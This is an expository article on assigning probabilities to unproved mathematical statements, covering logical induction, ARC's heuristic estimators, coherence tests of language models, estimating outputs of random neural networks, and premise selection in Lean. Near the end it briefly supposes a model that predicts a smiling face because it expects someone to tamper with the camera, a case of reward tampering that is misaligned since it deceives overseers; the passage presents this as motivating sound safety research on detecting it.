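Gaifman also proposed a rule that matches Gödel's remark about π. Under this rule, the probability that every number has some property is the limit, as k grows, of the probability that the first k numbers all have it. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each of its cases is a theorem that a calculation can prove, so every finite batch of cases has probability 1, and so does the conjecture. If it is false, it has probability 0. The rule therefore requires the reasoner to know whether the conjecture is true before checking anything. Mercier and colleagues show that the rule gives every statement of arithmetic probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define these truth values, so no program can compute the probabilities.

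A more modest aim is a program that keeps revising its answers until they settle at coherent values. Mercier and colleagues construct one that obeys the three basic rules. Gaifman's extra rule would make even this impossible, because arithmetic can define anything that a program approaches in this way. A theory that programs can approximate must therefore give up either coherence or Gödel's claim about checking cases, and logical induction gives up Gödel's claim.

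### A market in mathematical statements

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley developed logical induction as part of agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised machine should reason and decide, including about programs like itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a typical use, in which a program must judge how likely another program is to cooperate with it before it can prove the answer either way.

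The theory treats each statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share and has to buy or sell at that price, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes its results. By day n, for example, it might have published everything provable from the Peano axioms in at most n characters.

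Programs called traders bet against the reasoner. A trader takes the day number n and all the prices so far, and computes what to buy and sell. Its running time may grow from day to day, but no faster than some fixed power of n.

Some shares never pay out, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove some statements. The theory therefore values a trader's holdings in every scenario still possible on a given day. A scenario marks each statement true or false, consistently with the published theorems and the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all scenarios possible at the time, never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader of this kind can exploit.

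Suppose the reasoner always sells shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents each, and a trader buys one a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then. From that day on, every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day with no limit on its total profit.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two lemmas holds, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each together cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either lemma.

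The reasoner's prices and the trades depend on each other, which causes trouble with a statement such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a share in it is worth $1. Otherwise, the share is worthless. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. *Logical Induction* avoids this by requiring the size of each trade to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that finding such prices for many statements at once requires Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

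The paper's logical inductor consists of two programs. The first, the trading firm, pools the traders, adding one more each day. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget. It also multiplies the trades of trader k's b-dollar copy by 2^(−k−b). The second program, the market maker, finds prices each day at which the firm's combined trades can gain almost nothing in any scenario. The permitted gain shrinks fast enough from day to day that the total gain stays bounded.

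This is enough to stop every trader. The most that all the copies can lose between them is

Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars,

where the sum runs over all k and b from 1 upward. If some trader could exploit the market, its copy with a large enough budget would gain without limit, and losses of $2 elsewhere could not cancel that. The firm as a whole would then gain without limit too, which the market maker prevents.

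### A distant digit of π

Let the nth statement be that the digit of π in position 10^n is a 7. Known methods need at least about 10^n steps to find that digit, far more than a trader has on day n. Assume that one in ten of these statements is true, and that no trader can pick out in advance a set of positions where 7s are unusually common or rare.

If the nth share kept costing 4 cents on day n, a trader could buy these shares and gain an average of 6 cents on each, because one in ten pays $1. If it kept costing 30 cents, a trader could sell and gain an average of 20 cents. The prover takes far longer to settle each digit than the market takes to offer the next one, so the trader has to limit its risk by holding no more than about one unsettled share at a time. Its profits grow very slowly but without limit. A logical inductor rules out such a trader, so the price of the nth statement on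 day n must approach 10 cents.

The prover eventually works out each digit, and the price of the statement about it then goes from 10 cents to $1 or $0. Until then, the market gives the same 10 percent probability as the random model of π. The random model assumes this figure, whereas the market derives it from the digits the prover has already worked out. Both depend on the digits being unpredictable in practice, which nobody has proved.

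### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. They designed logical induction so that a program can compute its prices and no efficient trader can exploit them, and proved that the other ten properties follow from these two. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

For example, the price of every statement converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying low and selling high forever. The trader would have to hold no more than one share at a time, because buying ever larger numbers of shares would expose it to unlimited losses, and a trader with unlimited possible losses does not count as exploiting the market. The limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense.

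The market also learns patterns in theorems before they are proved. Suppose an efficient program prints one theorem a day, and the proofs lengthen so fast that the prover falls further behind each day. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1. *Logical Induction* compares this to G. H. Hardy reading the unproved formulas of Srinivasa Ramanujan. After enough of the formulas had been verified, Hardy could trust the next one long before he could prove it. If only 99 percent of the program's statements were true, and the false ones followed no detectable pattern, the price would approach 99 cents.

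Prices also come to reflect logical relations between unsettled statements. If each group in a long series contains seven statements, of which exactly three are provably true, the prices in a group eventually add up to about $3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

The market is calibrated in the sense that, among the statements it prices near 80 cents, the proportion that are true approaches 80 percent if it approaches any value at all. It may not, because truths can come in blocks. Suppose the blocks contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on, the statements in each block are all true or all false, and nobody can predict which. The right price for each statement is 50 cents. But if a block of a billion turns out true, it makes up 90 percent of all the statements so far, and a false block of ten billion then brings the proportion of truths down to 10 percent or less. At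 either point the prices look badly calibrated. In such cases the market is reliably unbiased only on a selection of statements spaced far enough apart that each answer is available before the market prices the next. Lemmas in a research project can easily form blocks, since several may depend on the same mistaken assumption.

### What the theorems leave out

Gödel's claim about π fails in this market if the axioms cannot prove his statement. If the statement is true but unprovable, every case checked will confirm it, but its price will never approach $1 because the price of its negation cannot fall to 0. If it did, a trader with a dollar could buy one share of the negation when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than the dollar. The prover never rules the negation out, so in some scenario each of those shares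 is worth $1, and the trader's possible worth grows without limit.

The final price therefore differs from both the probability that the statement is true and the probability that a proof exists. If Dyson's statement about powers of two and five is true but unprovable, the probability of truth should be 1 and the probability of a proof should be 0, while the price settles between them.

The theorems also don't constrain prices on any particular date. If the reasoner sets every price to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, since traders can profit from that mistake only once. The same is true of any finite number of bad days. *Logical Induction* opens by asking how much Zhang's bound on prime gaps should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. The criterion doesn't determine that amount, nor does it resolve Boolos's question about 0.999.

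MacFie doubts that a conjecture has a unique correct probability. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has imagined a paper from about 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. MacFie argues that such a number would be partly subjective, because it depends on which family of problems the forecaster assigns the conjecture to.

No program can compute a deadline by which the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any price below $1, a date after which the statement must cost more than that if it is a theorem. Then one could decide whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If it is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the price settles below $1 and will still be too low when one of the deadlines passes. Such a procedure would decide provability in arithmetic,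 which no program can do.

Mercier and colleagues make a similar complaint about their own construction. Statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve with more data. Mercier and colleagues call probabilities without a known rate of improvement "wholly unsatisfying", and the criticism applies equally to logical induction.

A logical inductor also doesn't help anyone decide which of ten lemmas to try. It assigns a probability to every statement in the language and can't be made to concentrate on one of them. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, studied how to direct effort, using the size of a search and the progress made so far to estimate whether a claim is true and to decide how long to keep thinking. For example, suppose a claim starts at 0.5, and a counterexample, if there is one,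 is equally likely to be anywhere in a finite search. If the first half of the search finds nothing, the probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. The reasoner can then weigh the benefit of finishing the search against the delay.

The running time alone would rule out practical use, and *Logical Induction* calls the algorithm "ultimately impractical". The paper suggests trying a small market with fast, simple traders in a limited area of mathematics, but leaves open whether this would work.

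### Learning beliefs through self-play

Huang (2019) proposed in *On Learning to Prove* that a prover could learn its probabilities by playing against itself, as programs learned Go and chess. The proposal uses the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's method for listing every kind of world that a logical language can describe, up to a given depth of nested quantifiers ("for every", "there exists"). The prover divides probability among these kinds of world, and a statement's probability is the total for those in which it holds.

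Some of the possibilities contain hidden contradictions. In Huang's game, players take turns to work out which possibilities are consistent, and the outcomes train the prover's beliefs. Huang deliberately lets logically equivalent statements have different probabilities until training is complete, because a prover that always gave them the same probability would already have to know which statements are equivalent. A prover built on these beliefs makes no false deductions as long as it never assigns probability 0 to a possibility it has not refuted. It is guaranteed to find every proof only once it has become logically omniscient.

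The obstacle is the number of possibilities. Even a language with a single relation, "less than", and descriptions that involve two individuals at a time has about 10^154 possible worlds. An individual either is or is not less than itself. A second individual can relate to it in eight ways, and for each of these, such an individual either exists or doesn't. That makes 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of individual. A possible world is a choice of which kinds exist, so there are 2^512 worlds. Each further level of nesting makes the number vastly larger. Huang suggested merging possibilities that differ only in minor details, although this would miss some proofs. Huang did not implement the game.

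### Do language models' probabilities add up?

Most provers today are built on language models, and nothing in a language model's design makes its probabilities coherent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested two models on 160 questions about everyday language and biomedical research, each with three possible answers. For each answer, they asked for the probability that it was correct and, separately, the probability that it was not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1.

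Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, gave probabilities for a statement and its negation whose sum missed 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated questions would explain. Its probabilities for the three answers to a question added up to 1.14 on average. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, did worse. When the researchers measured how likely it was to begin its reply with "yes", the sums missed 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. When they asked it to state its probabilities as numbers, the average miss was 0.122.

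If these probabilities were prices, a trader who knew nothing about the subject could make about 29 cents per pair from the first set of Qwen's answers. The trader would buy both shares when their prices add up to less than $1 and sell both when they add up to more. Not every model is this inconsistent. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

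None of these questions were mathematical, but the same test would work on open conjectures. It does not require knowing the right answer, so a researcher could run it today on probabilities whose calibration may not be testable for centuries. Passing it would prove little by itself, since a model that answers 0.5 to every question also passes.

The test does not apply to the chances of finding a proof. A prover might have a 0.05 chance of proving a conjecture within a week and a 0.01 chance of disproving it. These add up to a 0.06 chance of settling the conjecture, and the remaining 0.94 is the chance that it is still open at the end of the week.

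## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

A logical inductor adjusts its prices in response to results, not arguments alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would not raise its price for the twin prime conjecture when given the calculation that predicts infinitely many pairs. Its prices would reflect such calculations only after many of them had turned out right. A mathematician who follows the calculation becomes more confident at once. Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making advanced AI systems safe, want a program that does the same, which they call a heuristic estimator.

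A heuristic estimator takes the formal definition of a number and a set of arguments in a formal language, and returns a best guess at the number. To get the probability of a statement, one applies the estimator to a quantity that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator does not search for arguments, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments it is given. The kernel of a proof assistant likewise checks proofs found elsewhere, but it needs a complete proof to verify a statement, and one valid proof settles the question. The estimator returns a number even when it has no arguments, and any later argument can change that number.

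*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any calculation, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

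Arguments in real mathematics interact more than this. Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers, and revise their estimate as they take more into account.

| Argument added | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 2.8% |
| 6⁴ + b⁴ is not a fourth power for any b up to 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiples of a solution are also solutions, so only those without a common factor need counting | 1.4% |
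| Fourth powers, and sums of two of them, are denser at the low end of each range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking a modest number of small cases then lowers the chance to about 0.01 percent. Fermat proved there is no solution, so the last two arguments in the table moved the estimate away from the truth, although both are sound.

### Proofs, samples and heuristic estimates

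Heuristic estimates can address questions that neither proof nor experiment can settle. One example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, produces all zeros. Each input has a chance of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, so nobody could find one by trying inputs at random. But there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs. If their outputs are independent, the expected number of successes is 1, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

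Sampling differs from heuristic estimation even where both work. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* compares them on the task of estimating an average score for the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have a total score of 40, sampling puts the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble these. A heuristic estimate that treats the scores as unrelated leaves every unchecked number at its default of 0, and puts the average at 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

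The heuristic estimate is much better here because the scores behave like unrelated coin flips. If there were a hidden bias towards even numbers of factors, sampling would detect it, but the heuristic estimate would miss it until somebody supplied an argument for it. Christiano and colleagues concede that a thousand successful tests of a circuit are more convincing than a heuristic argument that the circuit nearly always succeeds. They object that the tests do not show why it succeeds. The tests would give the same result if someone had scrambled the circuit's design beyond recognition, whereas an argument has to identify the part of the design that produces the behaviour.

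### From a product to a circuit

The presumption of independence takes the expected product of two quantities to be the product of their expected values. Roll a die and multiply the number on top by the number underneath. Each number averages 3.5, so the estimate is 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25. Then someone points out that opposite faces of a die add up to 7, so a high number on top means a low one underneath. The exact rule is

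E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of the product (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]). For the die it is −2.92, which corrects the estimate to 9.33. This is the true average of the possible products, 6, 10 and 12.

Christiano and colleagues suggest studying estimators on circuits, which combine simple operations. For a Boolean circuit, which computes with bits, the task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the inputs are random.

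An example circuit has three input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃. Gate A outputs 1 when z₁ and z₃ differ and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1. Gate B outputs 1 when z₁ and z₃ differ and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1. The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of A and B does.

The bits z₁ and z₃ differ half the time, and at least one of two bits is 1 three quarters of the time, so assuming independence gives each gate a 3/8 probability of being 1. If the gates are also independent of each other, the output is 1 with probability 2 × (3/8) × (5/8) = 30/64. But both gates need z₁ and z₃ to differ, so they tend to be 1 together. Their covariance is 7/64. Adding it raises the probability that both gates are 1 from 9/64 to 16/64, which lowers the estimate for the output to 16/64, or one quarter. This is exact, since only two of the eight inputs, 100 and 001, produce a 1.

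Cumulant propagation does this systematically for circuits that add and multiply ordinary numbers. It works through the circuit gate by gate and calculates each gate's mean and its covariances with other gates from those of earlier gates. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and the circuit computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). The factors have means 0 and 1, so multiplying the means gives an estimate of 0 for the mean of the product. But the factors share z₂, so their covariance is 1, and adding it gives the correct mean of 1.

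Products of three or more quantities require more than covariances. The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting the contributions of the means and the pairwise covariances:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Higher cumulants extend the pattern to larger groups. In a normal (Gaussian) distribution, every cumulant from the third upward is zero. The algorithm treats any cumulant it does not track as zero, which generalises the presumption of independence. In this setting, an argument is a list of cumulants worth tracking. Tracking more usually improves the estimate but takes more computing time.

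Unfortunately, the assumption can lead to impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z, the algorithm sets it to 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2,

although a square cannot be negative. A better default here is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since X and Z are both closely tied to Y, and it gives +0.42. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative estimates with zero would discard the information behind them and make the estimates inconsistent with one another.

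### Conditions on an estimator

Christiano and colleagues list six conditions that a good estimator should meet, whatever arguments it has received:

- The estimate for a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y.
- The estimator respects proofs. A proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate for X at 0 or above.
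- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate for XY is the product of the estimates for X and Y.

Even linearity rules out some simple estimators, such as one that returns the midpoint of the proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything further about them. This estimator gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the four products is 1, so the estimates should add up to 1.

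Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all six conditions. Cumulant propagation meets all of them except respect for proofs. Eric Neyman later found an algorithm for Boolean circuits that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs, but according to the 2024 paper, uninformative arguments change the algorithm's estimates.

Two of the conditions are also not stated precisely, since nobody has defined what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related. A careless definition might allow an argument to prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, so one could reach any conclusion by choosing the property. A useful estimator would have to accept the standard argument about twin primes and keep roughly the same estimate whatever misleading arguments came with it. Christiano and colleagues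 believed that every fully precise estimator they knew of would also accept spurious arguments.

### Unpredictable errors

The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The paper's iterated estimation condition is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

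In the square-root example, the estimate is 90 before anyone computes a digit. Learning the digit for √101 will move the estimate up or down, but the expected value of the new estimate should still be 90. If a rise to 90.5 were predictable, the estimator should already have returned 90.5.

A companion condition, error orthogonality, requires that the error in one estimate appear uncorrelated with the estimates of other quantities from the same arguments. If the estimate for X tended to be high whenever the estimate for Y was too low, adding a fraction of X's estimate to Y's would make Y's more accurate.

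Both conditions are hard to use because they constrain how the estimator estimates its own output. A program could meet the iterated estimation condition by recognising questions about its own output and repeating its current answer. The conditions also cover only questions that contain the estimator's own code, so they do not determine its answer to a simple question.

The paper therefore considers a condition without self-reference, called accuracy, which requires an estimator's errors to average zero over a chosen family of problems and to be uncorrelated with given predictors. Linear regression can combine several estimates to meet this condition, but the calculation may be infeasible. For the expected product of many normally distributed variables, combining just two partial calculations by regression can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which has no known efficient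 method.

Accuracy also conflicts with sensible ways of combining arguments. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is a sum over every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column, where each choice contributes the product of its entries. For the grid with rows 1, 2 and 3, 6, it is 1 × 6 + 2 × 3 = 12. One simple estimate respects the rule about rows but ignores columns, and gives 13.5. Another respects columns but ignores rows, and gives 16. Ignoring both rules gives 18. A natural way to combine them is

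13.5 × 16 / 18 = 12,

which is exact here because one row is a multiple of the other. But this combination fails the accuracy condition, while regression, which meets it, can give a negative permanent for a grid with no negative entries. The results also depend on the family of problems, and the authors saw no principled way to choose one. They rejected accuracy and had no replacement that satisfied them.

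### One-sided arguments

A dishonest advocate can mislead a heuristic estimator without making a false claim, by choosing which facts to prove. Valid proofs of a statement don't have this problem, because they all lead to the same verdict, whoever supplies them. In the example of the twenty square roots, the sixth digits add up to 78, and the initial estimate of their sum is 90. Nine of the digits are 5 or more. An advocate who correctly proves only those nine values raises the estimate to 109.5, and one who correctly proves only the other eleven lowers it to 58.5.

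With twenty digits, the effect ends once someone has worked out all of them. For some infinite sums it never ends, and an advocate can push the estimate as high or as low as they like at any stage. Christiano and colleagues show that letting two advocates take turns does not solve this. In one of their examples, a third of the terms are based on +2 and the rest on −1, with later terms scaled down. The +2s and −1s cancel on average, and the sum is finite. But the advocate for a high estimate reveals a +2 term each turn, while the other can reveal only a −1 term, so the estimate rises without limit. Even when the quantity is proven to lie between −1 and 1, as in another example, well-chosen arguments can keep swinging the estimate from near one end to near the other forever.

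Christiano and colleagues reply that the estimate is still reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. If an advocate has, one would also have to consider how they chose the arguments and what the lack of a stronger one implies. Their estimator considers neither. They also think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities like these sums, and say that it would call the whole project into question if it affected ordinary ones.

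Another reply is to judge the arguments themselves. The 2024 paper discusses surprise accounting, a proposal by Jacob Hilton of ARC that penalizes an argument for each computation it contains. An argument that lists nine selected digits would receive nine penalties and explain nothing, while a short argument for why the digits tend to be high would receive a small penalty. This helps in searching for good arguments, but a bad argument can still mislead the estimator.

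A prover that used an estimator to choose lemmas would have the same problem. If it searched only for arguments in favour of a lemma useful to its proof, it would inflate its estimate of the lemma's probability, even if a kernel had checked every argument.

### The no-coincidence principle

This work is based on the belief that a striking pattern in mathematics always has an explanation. Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, if 11 percent of the decimal digits of π were 3s, he would expect a reason, though perhaps not a proof.

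The cubic Fermat equation was a case where an algebraic reason overturned the usual count of expected solutions. Without such a reason, the count is typically right. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ it also predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there are none, but Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988, and the smallest solution is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

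Christiano and colleagues expect that when a heuristic estimate fails, there is an explanation, as there is in the cubic case. They call an estimator sound if, whenever arguments have lowered the probability of a true statement towards zero, some further argument can raise it again. They doubt that anyone could prove an interesting estimator sound, because that would mean proving that no true statement holds by coincidence.

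The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit on 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should produce such an output. The chance that none do is about e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10^445. Some circuits do produce none, and for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ones.

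The conjecture says that an efficient checking program exists for circuits of any size. For every circuit with the property, some short piece of advice makes the program accept, while for 99 percent of random circuits no advice does. Replacing 99 percent with 100 would turn the conjecture into NP = coNP, which would imply that every logical formula without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Few computer scientists believe that NP = coNP. The 99 percent version lets the program accept some circuits that lack the property, just as a heuristic argument may sometimes support a false statement.

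The Alignment Research Center believes the conjecture is true but probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. A proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. A refutation might lead the group to change its research direction.

The principle allows for ordinary luck. Hilton explains that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of occurring, about ten will occur, and none of them needs a reason. The principle applies when coincidences happen much more often than this.

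### Rare failures in neural networks

ARC mainly wants to estimate how neural networks behave. If an AI system does something disastrous on one input in a million, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 99 percent chance of missing it. Proving that a system never fails is far harder, and a proof of manageable length may not exist for a large network. A heuristic estimator could in principle estimate the one-in-a-million failure probability from the network's weights, without finding an input that causes a failure.

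The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour in this way and train a model until the estimate is acceptably low. It also hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for a bad reason. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a smiling face on camera, which might be because it expects a smiling person to be in the room or because it expects someone to tamper with the camera.

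Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the more concrete goal of understanding the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling allows. The group's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method that works from the weights can at least match sampling on average over random networks of that type. Such a method must never assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. According to *Low probability estimation*, earlier methods that used a network's internal workings beat naive sampling at estimating how likely rare outputs are. The team later turned to simpler networks with random weights.

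In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved the goal for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a grid of weights, and every layer except the last then applies a fixed function to each result. In most of the experiments this function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers drew the weights at random, kept them fixed, and estimated the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

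Their method is a form of cumulant propagation. It starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, along with higher cumulants up to a chosen order K, without running any input through the network. It replaces the fixed functions with polynomials. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once need special treatment because they stay large as the network gets wider. With this treatment and a related correction, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width. When the researchers removed both, the error stopped shrinking with width.

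For a network of width n, sampling takes about n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε², because it requires 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes only about n/ε² operations, which in a sufficiently wide network is fewer by a factor proportional to n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a target error ε² no larger than about 1/n².

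In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions had errors about 1,000 times smaller than those from sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, using the same amount of arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in the current code, steps that add little to the count take up most of the running time.

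The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed a network with four hidden layers so that its final step tested whether a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often it did. The method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events rarer than about 1 in 5,695, estimating from that many samples is worse than always answering zero. The new method's typical error was under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it outperformed every alternative tested for events nearly 10,000 times rarer.

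All these guarantees apply to networks at initialisation, before training has changed their random weights. Training gives the weights structure, and a method that treats them as random may then be badly wrong. The researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples.

For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to supply the structure as additional arguments. But most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's workings could be hidden in this way, studying its final weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms. It has not yet found a non-trivial example that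 it fully understands of identifying and using such structure.

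## Experiments on choosing useful theorems

Heuristic estimators are still mostly theoretical, but for more than twenty years provers have used learned guesses to direct their searches. Most of this work is about how a prover chooses which theorems from an existing library to use in a new proof.

It can't try them all. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, counted 265,348 usable theorems and definitions in Mathlib and Lean's core libraries. With b choices at each of D steps, a prover faces b^D possible sequences. If a proof applies three library results in the right order, there are

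265,348³ ≈ 1.9 × 10^16

sequences to try, which would take about 590,000 years at a thousand a second. A selector that cuts the library to 16 candidates leaves 16³ = 4,096 sequences, or four seconds of work.

The short search succeeds only if all three results are among the 16. With a list of 16, the best selector that Zhu and colleagues trained finds, on average, 63.5 percent of the results used in a human-written proof, a percentage called recall. Its recall rises to 72.7 percent with a list of 32. If each of the three results independently has that chance of making the list, all three make it 26 percent of the time with 16 candidates and 38 percent with 32. Searching with the longer list takes eight times as long.

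When a needed theorem is missing, the prover may still find a longer proof, perhaps by deriving the theorem again. Two extra steps would lengthen the search from four seconds to 17 minutes, and seven would lengthen it to 35 years.

Useful results can be hard to recognise. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (x^p − 1)/(x − 1) has no factorisation over the integers when p is prime. The classical proof makes a substitution and applies Eisenstein's criterion. A shorter Lean proof combines three results from distant parts of Mathlib: the formula for a geometric sum, a theorem identifying the quotient as a cyclotomic polynomial, and a theorem that cyclotomic polynomials never factor. The last two are hard to recognise as useful because the original problem doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials.

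### Learning from past proofs

A library of proofs can serve as training data because each proof shows which theorems its author used. Zhu and colleagues extracted 469,965 goals from 206,005 proofs, including goals from partway through a proof. They paired each goal with the results used in the whole proof, about 12 on average.

Their selector is a small language model that turns every goal and every library result into a list of numbers. The score of a result for a goal is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which lies between −1 and 1. In training, the model compares a result that the proof used with many that it did not, and adjusts itself to increase

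e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s/τ)).

Here s₊ is the score of the used result, the sum runs over the scores s of the unused ones, and τ is 0.05. Suppose the used result scores 0.8. With one unused result that scores 0.6, the fraction is 0.98, but with a hundred such results it is only 0.35, so separating the scores further would still raise it a lot. The sum leaves out other results from the same proof, since the model should rank those highly too. For a new goal, the selector returns the results with the highest scores.

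These scores estimate how useful each theorem on the list is. Every theorem there already has a proof, so the scores don't measure the chance that it is true. They also differ from a value function, which rates an unfinished goal or proof.

Training counts a theorem as useful only if the recorded proof uses it, so theorems that would help in a different proof are mislabeled. If the recorded proof of the polynomial example uses cyclotomic polynomials, Eisenstein's criterion counts as a wrong answer, although the classical proof depends on it. A selector that recommends it is penalized in both training and testing. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem in a test set of 69 research-level theorems by grouping interchangeable results and having experts add alternative proofs for some theorems. Most studies compare against a single proof, so their recall figures can be too low. The number of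 theorems a prover proves is a better measure.

### From Sledgehammer to LeanDojo

*Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) traces the first large experiments to 2003, when a program learned from the Mizar library which facts tend to go with which symbols. Sledgehammer, a "hammer" for the proof assistant Isabelle, followed in 2004. A hammer selects facts, sends them with the goal to an external automatic prover, and rebuilds any returned proof in the proof assistant.

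Sledgehammer's original filter, MePo, uses no learning. It starts from the symbols in the goal and adds facts that share them, giving extra weight to rare symbols. It then repeats the process with the symbols in those facts until the list is long enough. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Lean version, their hammer proved 26.3 percent of the test theorems, compared with 16.9 percent with no selection.

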